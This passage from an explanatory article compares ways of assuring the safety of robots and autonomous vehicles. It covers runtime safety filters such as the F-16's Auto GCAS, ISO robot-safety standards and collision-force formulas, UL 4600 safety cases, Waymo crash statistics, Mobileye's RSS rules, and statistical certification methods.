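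*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar method to relax the requirements of Simplex. The decision module checks each plan from the fallback controller as it arrives, so nobody needs to verify that controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions among simulated F-16s even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

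*Reducing Safety Interventions* claims that the guarantee carries over from simulation to real robots because the calculation uses whole sets of possible positions. This is true only if those sets contain every position that the real arm and person take. Someone must still supply in advance the top speed of each body part, the arm's longest stopping distance and the sensor error. The method needs far less advance computation than solving a game, but it needs equally good information about people.

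### The record in the air

Advocates most often cite the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a Simplex system in which the pilot is the nominal controller. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

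Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the nominal controller, so no proof about that controller could have helped once he was unconscious.

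Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its own undated page, *Auto GCAS*. According to Air Combat Command, the laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights during development, without a failure.

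These rescues are real, and few safety filters have a comparable record. But both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they leave out the crashes it failed to prevent. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

Auto GCAS was also designed first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and only third to prevent collisions, so preventing collisions was never an absolute hard constraint. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can switch it off. To decide how late a recovery could start, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds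 to spare would not annoy an alert pilot.

A more recent example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly, though people often confuse two sets of its tests. In 2023, machine-learning programs flew it in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, at distances down to 2,000 feet. The Air Force announcement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes the fallback as human pilots on board who could disconnect the software. They never needed to during the dogfights, which is some evidence that the software and preparation were good, but no evidence about automatic shields.

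A safety filter did fly on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot trying to defeat it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report the results. The fallback manoeuvre was a level U-turn. The filter, which is a barrier built from a backup manoeuvre, simulates this turn from the current state and computes the smallest margin h by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then mixes the two sets of commands, giving the fallback manoeuvre the weight

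λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive constant. Far from any limit λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit h is zero and λ is one, so the fallback manoeuvre has full control.

The filter completed all 14 test points in five flights. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb or dive through those limits, and it stayed out of forbidden airspace that he repeatedly tried to enter. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the model simplified how the real aircraft responds to commands. It also bobbed near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth. Fourteen successes are too few to establish a failure rate, and Singletary, who also led the deep-fryer tests, heads a company that develops such safety software. The flights do show that a filter with a simplified model can restrain a determined pilot in a full-sized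 jet.

### Known terrain and moving people

Terrain does not move. If the person in the grid example never moved either, the robot could continue at a gap of 3 instead of 5 and brake at 2 instead of 3. Terrain can also be mapped in advance. Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from its navigation equipment and the height of the ground from a database, whereas a robot in a workshop has to find each person anew with sensors, including anyone standing behind a stack of parts. An aircraft close to the ground can nearly always escape by climbing, but a robot arm has no direction that is sure to be free of people.

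An F-16 also spends most of its time well clear of the ground, so a system that acts only in the last 1.5 seconds rarely disturbs a flight. The bench arm works within reach of a person all day. Its shield would slow it from 0.5 m/s whenever a hand came within about 0.93 metres, which happens at every hand-over, and would let it do little more than creep over the last 10 cm. One pilot told the researchers who studied Auto GCAS that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A worker would also have a reason to turn off the shield, because it would slow the robot for every screw, several times a minute.

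## The case for certified safety functions

A worker can switch off a shield, and a shield can also fail by itself. Barrier functions and runtime shields run as software, and their proofs depend on the computer, sensors and brakes working correctly. Machine-safety engineers assume that each of these parts will eventually fail and design the machine to stop when one does. Their discipline, functional safety, protects people with a few simple functions, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a gate. These functions run on hardware whose failure rate engineers have estimated.

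The argument for simplicity is that an engineer can list the ways a relay can fail and check what the robot does in each case. Nobody can make such a list for a quadratic-program solver on an ordinary computer, where the solver shares the processor with an operating system and dozens of other programs. If that computer freezes while the arm is moving towards a hand, the filter's correct mathematics will not protect the hand.

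### From a hazard to a performance level

The work begins with a risk assessment, in which an engineer lists everything people do near the robot, including cleaning it and clearing jams, and estimates how likely each task is to injure them and how badly. The best remedy is to remove the hazard, for example by rounding the gripper's edges or fitting a weaker motor. Guards and safety functions address the remaining hazards, and warnings come last.

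A safety function is a protective behaviour with a defined trigger and response. For the bench arm, one might be "if the gripper exceeds 250 mm/s while a worker is within reach, stop the arm". The standard ISO 13849-1 uses a decision tree to set how reliable the function must be, based on whether the injury would be permanent, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. If the arm could permanently injure someone who works beside it all day, but moves slowly enough to dodge, the function needs performance level (PL) d. If the worker could not dodge it, the function needs PL e, the highest level.

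| Performance level | Average dangerous failures per hour | At the worst rate in the band, one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The years in the table are years of continuous operation. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, but it can injure someone only if they then need the protection. Still, if 10,000 robots each have a PL d function and work 2,000 hours a year, those functions will together fail dangerously between 2 and 20 times a year. The one-in-a-billion standard of commercial aviation is 100 to 1,000 times stricter.

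### Redundancy and fault detection

If a relay's contacts weld together, it can no longer cut the power to a robot arm's motors. Engineers therefore often put two relays in series, so that either can stop the arm. But if one welds shut, nobody will notice, and the arm will run with a single working relay until that one fails too. A safety controller therefore has to check after each stop that both relays opened, and prevent the arm from restarting if one did not.

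ISO 13849-1 sorts safety-related control systems into categories. Categories B and 1 have one channel and no monitoring. Category 2 has one channel that the machine tests regularly. Category 3 usually has two channels, and a single fault must not disable the safety function.

Testing can provide much of the safety benefit of a second channel. A single channel that fails dangerously once in 62 years on average, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, reaches PL c. If automatic tests catch 90% of those failures in time, the rate falls to 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The table in ISO 13849-1 gives a higher rate, 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, largely because the test equipment can fail too, but both rates are within PL d.

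These calculations cover parts that wear out or break at random, but not programming mistakes. Two channels that run the same faulty program will fail together. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, argues that in complex technology such design faults are a bigger concern than random hardware failures.

### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

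The engineer was writing about ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and had served on the committee that revised it. The 2011 edition required PL d with category 3 for robot safety functions by default. ISO replaced that edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the factory, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings.

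Dual-channel hardware is no longer mandatory. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) of INAIL, Italy's national institute for insurance against accidents at work, compare the old edition with the final draft of the new one. A manufacturer can now also reach the required level with a single tested channel if it has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the figure calculated above. According to ELE Times, the committee took years to agree on this limit. The Analog Devices engineer, whose company sells semiconductors and stands to gain, welcomes the change because modern semiconductors can be more reliable than older mechanical parts and can test themselves more often. The limit is in the better half of the PL d band, so a single-channel design must still do better than the minimum for that level.

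IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, deputy chairman of a German committee on robot safety, also reports that the blanket rule has largely gone. An annex to Part 2 instead lists almost every safety function a robot application might need and gives each a default level. The default is PL d for a protective stop, which a sensor or gate switch triggers, and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. The default for an emergency stop is only PL c, presumably because it depends on someone seeing the danger and reaching the button, and so should not be the main protection. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a fuller risk assessment.

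The revision also spelled out much that the old edition had only implied. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which gives a robot maker's view, reports more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with just a few in 2011, and predicts that every manufacturer will have gaps to fill. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Each function may still be simple, but an integrator now has to make many of them work together, which weakens the claim that this approach is easy to check.

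#### Class I and Class II robots

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. To belong to Class I, a robot must meet all of these limits:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg
- the centre point of its tool can move no faster than 250 mm/s
- it can press with no more than 50 newtons

The safety functions of a Class I robot need only PL b, which makes sense because a robot that can hardly hurt anyone doesn't need very reliable protection. All other robots are Class II. As Ferraro and colleagues explain, the Class I limits apply to what the machine can physically do before any safety function restricts it. The bench arm can move at 0.5 m/s, so it is a Class II robot even if its software never lets it exceed 0.2 m/s.

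The class describes only the bare arm, however, and an integrator may attach a dangerous tool. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a protective stop that must halt both the robot, at PL b, and its gripper, at PL c. The combined function can reach at most PL b if the integrator knows only those two levels. If the tool requires PL d, the integrator must find a Class I robot with better safety hardware or add a separate protective device.

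#### Collaborative applications and cybersecurity

Part 1 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in the introduction that only an application can be developed and verified as collaborative. A light, slow arm may be safe beside a worker when it carries a sponge but not a knife. A large industrial arm can share a space with people if sensors stop it in time.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the separate specification for collaborative work. ISO/TS 15066 described four modes, of which three remain: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The fourth was a monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in its workspace. Part 1 no longer counts this as a collaborative capability.

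The new edition also requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. If an intruder can raise the speed limit over the network, even two perfectly reliable channels will enforce the wrong limit. New communication rules also address accidental errors, focusing on the black-channel approach, in which the safety devices treat the network as unreliable and check every message for loss, delay and corruption.

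#### Adoption in Europe and the United States

An ISO standard is not law, but in the European Union a machine built to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts this status under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A new regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the list that gives the standards their status expires the same day. The presumption would continue after that only if the Commission listed them again under the new regulation.

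The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3). According to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026), it adopts both ISO parts. American and Canadian experts wrote a third part for the companies that use the robots, whose duties the ISO standard does not cover.

### What a performance level leaves open

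A performance level limits how often a safety function fails to do what the engineer specified, but it does not ensure that the specification is right. If an integrator enters a speed limit of 2,500 mm/s instead of 250, a PL d function will reliably enforce the wrong limit. The level no longer applies to a guard once someone has bypassed it. So the worker's safety also depends on the calculations that turn a person's walking speed or pain threshold into a setting for the robot.

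### The distance for speed and separation monitoring

For speed and separation monitoring, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rewrites most of the six-part sum for the smallest permissible gap in terms of speeds and times. With T_r for the time before braking starts, T_s for the braking time, and Z for the two measurement errors together, the sum is

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

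Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other. The braking distance S_s and the intrusion allowance C are the same as before.

In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The intrusion allowance is 0.2 m and the measurement error is 0.1 m. The last column repeats the calculation for a robot moving at half the speed and braking equally hard.

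| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot stops | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Measurement error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Total** | **1.19 m** | **0.79 m** |

As in the UR3 example, the person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Slowing the robot helps mainly because the robot then stops sooner, and the person walks less far in that time. But even if the robot is barely moving, the reaction time and the two allowances still require a gap of 0.46 m, so under these assumptions a robot in this mode cannot hand anyone a screw.

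Like the grid shield, this distance does not protect a runner, who at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds before the robot stopped.

Nearly all the measurement error is in the person's position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives 0.1 mm as a typical error in the robot's own position, which is negligible. Locating the person requires external sensing systems built into the workcell, as Marvel and Norcross describe in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. These sensors must also meet the required performance level. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that the way a device works often rules it out as a safety component, although technical progress may later qualify it.

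Sensors that are good enough for a safety function may still be crude. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* points out that other robots and automated vehicles also enter a robot's workspace, often to bring it parts. If the sensor cannot tell a vehicle from a person, the robot has to slow down for both.

### The speed limit for power and force limiting

To set a speed for power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, m_R, represents the robot, the other, m_H, represents the part of the body it hits, and the spring, of stiffness k, represents the flesh. If the two approach each other at speed v, the energy that the spring has to absorb is

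½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

The combined quantity μ is called the reduced mass. A spring that presses back with force F has stored F²/2k of energy. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed at which the force just reaches its limit gives

v = F_max / √(μk)

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 uses a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow. With a robot of 10 kg, the reduced mass is 8 kg:

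v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

Brief blows and crushing have different force limits. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits for the back of the hand as 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that. Because a trapped body part cannot move away, engineers treat it as immovable, and μ becomes the full mass of the robot. The table applies the formula to the same 10 kg robot.

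| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Body mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 25 N/mm | Immovable | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Immovable | 0.16 m/s |

The robot is allowed to move more than eight times as fast near a free hand as near one it could pin to the bench. An integrator can therefore often gain more speed by redesigning the workplace so nothing can trap a hand than by buying a lighter robot.

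Few workplaces take advantage of this. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, integrators typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst collision possible at that workplace. If a hand could get trapped at a single point, the robot moves slowly everywhere. The paper proposes using neural networks to locate each part of the worker's body and letting the robot speed up when all of them are far enough away, although such a system would itself have to meet the safety requirements.

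### What real robots do when they hit something

The formula needs the robot's effective mass, which is how heavy the arm feels to whatever it strikes. ISO/TS 15066 allows engineers to estimate this as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the payload, but the real value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that the simple rule usually overestimates the mass and needlessly slows the robot. It proposes limiting the collision energy directly, much as Califano and co-authors did with a barrier function.

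*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) tested how well the formula predicts real impacts by measuring 934 of them with two collaborative arms, a Universal Robots UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa. Each arm moved straight down onto a force gauge on a table, as if to pin someone's hand. The gauge had the stiffness that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to a hand, and padding to imitate the back of the hand. The team varied the arm's speed from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s, the height of the impact, and its distance from the robot's base.

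The formula gives a single value for the whole workspace, but at the same speed the force could more than double from one position to another. The force was greatest at low positions near the base. For the UR10e, the formula allows 0.26 m/s if nothing is trapped, which should keep the force at the limit of 280 newtons. Svarny and colleagues fitted an equation to their measurements to predict the force at each position. For a point 0.61 m from the base and 0.14 m above its level, the equation predicts about 405 newtons at that speed, 45% over the limit. A certified speed limit set by the formula would not have prevented this, because the arm would have been moving at a permitted speed.

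Elsewhere the formula is too cautious. For a trapped hand, it limits the UR10e to 0.13 m/s and the KUKA arm to 0.16 m/s. Measurements at a point 0.8 m out and 0.4 m up show that 0.16 and 0.20 m/s, respectively, would be acceptable. So the formula makes robots slower than necessary in some places, as the energy-tank paper argues, but an engineer cannot assume that it always errs on the safe side.

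The two arms also behaved differently after the first impact. The UR10e's controller made it bounce back, so it never kept the gauge clamped, while the KUKA arm oscillated against it for some time. Svarny and colleagues conclude that the higher limit of 280 newtons could apply to the UR10e, which would allow 0.36 m/s at that point, nearly three times the formula's 0.13 m/s. This gain relies on the manufacturer's collision response working every time. An integrator who claimed it would need to know how reliable that response is, which impact measurements alone don't establish.

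They propose measuring each robot where it will work instead of relying on the formula. Measurements at nine positions and three speeds were enough to fit the equation. At positions and speeds not used for fitting, it underestimated the force by at most 3.6% for the UR10e and 9.3% for the KUKA arm, and they suggest adding 10% to every prediction. They do not expect the results to apply to other robots, or even to impacts in another direction by the same robot. The gauge was bolted to the table, so the tests leave out the extra speed of a hand moving towards the arm.

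### Pain, injury and sharp edges

Even a perfect prediction of the force would not determine how much force is acceptable. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on the point at which people begin to feel pain. Svarny and colleagues say these limits are hotly debated. They cite, among others, Han and co-authors (2018), who look for safe collision conditions by analysing skin injury, and Park and co-authors (2019), who assess pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots.

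A blunt blow usually has to be harder to injure someone than to cause pain, so limits based on injury would probably let robots move faster than limits based on pain. But a worker might reasonably object if a robot bumped them painfully several times a day, even if it never left a mark.

The shape of the object also matters. Much of the evidence on pain comes from a University of Mainz study in which, as Ferraro and colleagues report, researchers pressed a flat 1.4 cm² metal surface with rounded edges against volunteers. The 50-newton limit for Class I robots was below the onset of pain everywhere they tested. Over 0.5 cm², the smallest contact area in the new test method, 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which was also below the onset of pain.

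This is why the standard limits pressure as well as force, and why IBF Solutions describes the pressure limits as particularly important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. If a Class I robot held a screw with a 1 mm² tip pointing at the worker, the same 50 newtons would put 5,000 N/cm² of pressure on the skin.

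## The case for judging robots by measured performance

The limits in a standard and the conditions of a proof cover dangers that somebody anticipated. Engineers who judge robots by measured performance doubt that anyone can anticipate everything that will happen on a street or in a home. They would base their trust on what the robots do in service and revise it as they gather more evidence.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University is a leading advocate of judging robots by measured performance. He told a US House subcommittee that he was the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). In the abstract of his *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022), he supports monitoring vehicles after release because rare events keep coming to light and the surroundings change.

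UL 4600 is built around the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the bench arm, the main claim might be that the arm will not injure the worker. That claim would depend on smaller ones, such as that the arm stops within 0.4 seconds and that nobody reaches towards it faster than 2 m/s. A barrier-function proof can be part of the evidence, but the conditions it assumes become claims that may be false.

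The manufacturer has to keep checking those claims with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) includes collisions as indicators, along with early signs of trouble such as pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect. On the bench, an indicator might count reaches faster than 2 m/s. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists software updates and unforeseen changes in the environment among the things that can invalidate a safety case.

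The safety standard UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, according to its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow it while accepting quite different numbers of injuries.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failing is p per trial, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

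(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. It gives the 3% already mentioned for the deep-fryer filter's 100 failure-free runs. The X-62A's 14 failure-free test points are too few for the approximation, and the exact formula gives 19%.

The same rule works for hours of operation. The table assumes that each robot works 2,000 hours a year.

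| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One robot | 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (upper limit of PL d) | 3 million | 1,500 years | 8 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (upper limit of PL e) | 30 million | 15,000 years | 18 months |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (commercial aviation) | 3 billion | 1.5 million years | 150 years |

A single failure during the test raises the first requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. No laboratory can test a robot for that long, so engineers calculate a performance level from the failure rates of the parts.

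A large fleet can accumulate the operating hours needed to measure performance, but only if its robots are alike, their software stays the same, and somebody notices even silent failures such as a welded relay.

### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis have driven enough miles among the public for this kind of arithmetic to be useful. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026, and compares crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

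| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. A total of three could plausibly occur by chance if eight or nine crashes were expected, but not if 58 were.

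The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. For its own cars, it counts every crash in which another road user or object touches the car in traffic, whether the car was moving or stopped and whoever was at fault. The methods have passed peer review and the data are public, but Waymo did the analysis.

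An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. This is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people fail to report many such crashes.

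The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash counted and the city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco over a longer period.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower.

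#### Criticisms of the comparison

Many critics object to using the average human driver as the benchmark, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says that being safer than this is better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Koopman's *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats "safer than human" as only a starting point.

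The streets a car drives on also affect how many people it injures, because slower crashes cause fewer injuries whoever is driving. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so some of their crashes have nobody aboard to injure. Comparing crashes across all US operators, Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that people were injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only robotaxis with passengers were counted, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, however. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with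 airbag deployments fell as much as injury crashes did.

Another weakness is that operators write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to classify, from the text of the reports, which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text, although slanted wording would affect their judgement of who hit whom more than their count of crashes. They call reading every report by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other operator published its driverless mileage.

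Deaths are too rare to compare yet. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to rule out a worse rate. Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that this might take 20 years, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. The fleet now covers millions of miles a week, but it has not gone without a fatal crash. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to report fatalities separately. It also pools data from all its software versions, so its figures describe an average of past releases rather than the current one.

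### Mobileye's formal rules

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has tried to define safe driving on the same roads mathematically. It published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. The rules cover such matters as following distance, cutting in, right of way and places where a parked car might hide a child. The minimum distance to the car in front is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

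or zero if the formula gives less. Here v is the car's own speed and w the speed of the car in front. The first two terms are the distance covered during the reaction time ρ, in which the car might still be accelerating at a. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at b or harder. The fourth is the stopping distance of the car in front, if that car brakes as hard as B.

If two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap between them must be about 26 metres. If the car in front hits a wall and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the car behind needs 40 metres, so the rule does not prevent that collision.

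Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that a car following its rules will not cause a crash, with "cause" defined by those rules. If everyone followed the rules and the assumed values were correct, there would be no crashes. RSS doesn't guarantee that nobody will hit the car, or that the car's sensors will detect the vehicle in front.

The RSS following rule applies to the gap a car keeps from the vehicle ahead, while a crash record also reflects whether the car brakes in ways that surprise the driver behind. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse, whereas human drivers hit others about as often as they were hit. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

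### Guarantees estimated from data

Some theorists have moved towards statistical methods. They estimate a model's error from data instead of assuming a limit on it, and their guarantees account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

*Conformal prediction* is a widely used way to do this, and it needs no model of how people move. Suppose the bench arm predicts where the worker's hand will be in half a second, and an engineer records 99 prediction errors. To cover the next error with 95% probability, she takes the 95th smallest, because 95% of 100 (the 99 recorded errors plus the next one) is 95. If that error is 6 cm, the arm stays at least 6 cm from each predicted hand position.

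The 95% guarantee holds only if the next error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The 95% is also an average, so the ball could be large enough for slow reaches but too small for nearly all fast ones. An arm that makes ten predictions a second at 95% will be wrong about once every two seconds.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* that a controller's commands affect the data it receives next, so a smaller safety margin takes the robot into situations that the old data do not represent. Variants that keep adjusting the margin while the robot runs offer guarantees that hold only on average over time, which permits dangerous periods.

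#### Certifying a margin while the robot runs

Their own method adds a robustness margin c to a control barrier function that works in time steps. The filter must choose a command for which

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. If the real h ends up below its predicted value by no more than c, the true barrier condition holds and the robot stays in the safe set. A large c is safe but slows the robot, so the method starts with a large one and looks for evidence that a smaller one would do.

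For each smaller candidate it keeps a score E, which starts at 1. To test whether the chance of exceeding the candidate margin is below 10%, one version updates the score after every step:

E → E × [1 + ½(0.1 − Z)]

Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the candidate and 0 otherwise, so the score rises by 5% after a clean step and falls by 45% after an exceedance. If the true chance of an exceedance were 10% or more, the score could not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reached 20 would be at most 1 in 20. A score of 20 therefore certifies the candidate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call such a score an *e-value*. Reaching 20 takes 62 clean steps in a row, about twice what the rule of three requires, but the engineer can check the score at any time, and one exceedance does not end the test.

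The certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point during the test. Before using the smaller margin, the robot needs a known limit on how much the risk could have risen since then. The method also assumes a fallback margin that is always large enough and leaves the robot at least one permitted command. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the method does not require data from unchanging conditions, but someone must know in advance how fast conditions can change.

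Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze. With one group of settings, it cut the average margin by 48% and the journey time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. None of the 200 runs exceeded the chosen risk limit, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such runs is 1.5%. Two methods based on averages over time exceeded the limit at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of their runs.

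However, the limit was a 30% chance per step of breaking the barrier condition, and the robot broke it in 7.4% of steps. Breaking the condition means that h fell too fast, not necessarily that the robot collided with anything. But the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% just five steps after the first certificate could be issued. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per step would add only about 1% to that bound over 1,000 steps, but certifying it would take about 300,000 steps without a violation.

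### The next run

Theorists who insist on a proof reply that a robot with any finite record of safe runs can still fail on the next one. The bound 3/n never reaches zero, and it applies only if the next run resembles the earlier ones. If the bench arm's camera cannot detect a reflective sleeve, a million hours of operation will not expose the fault unless somebody wears one. A barrier proof covers every state in its model, including states that the robot has never visited.

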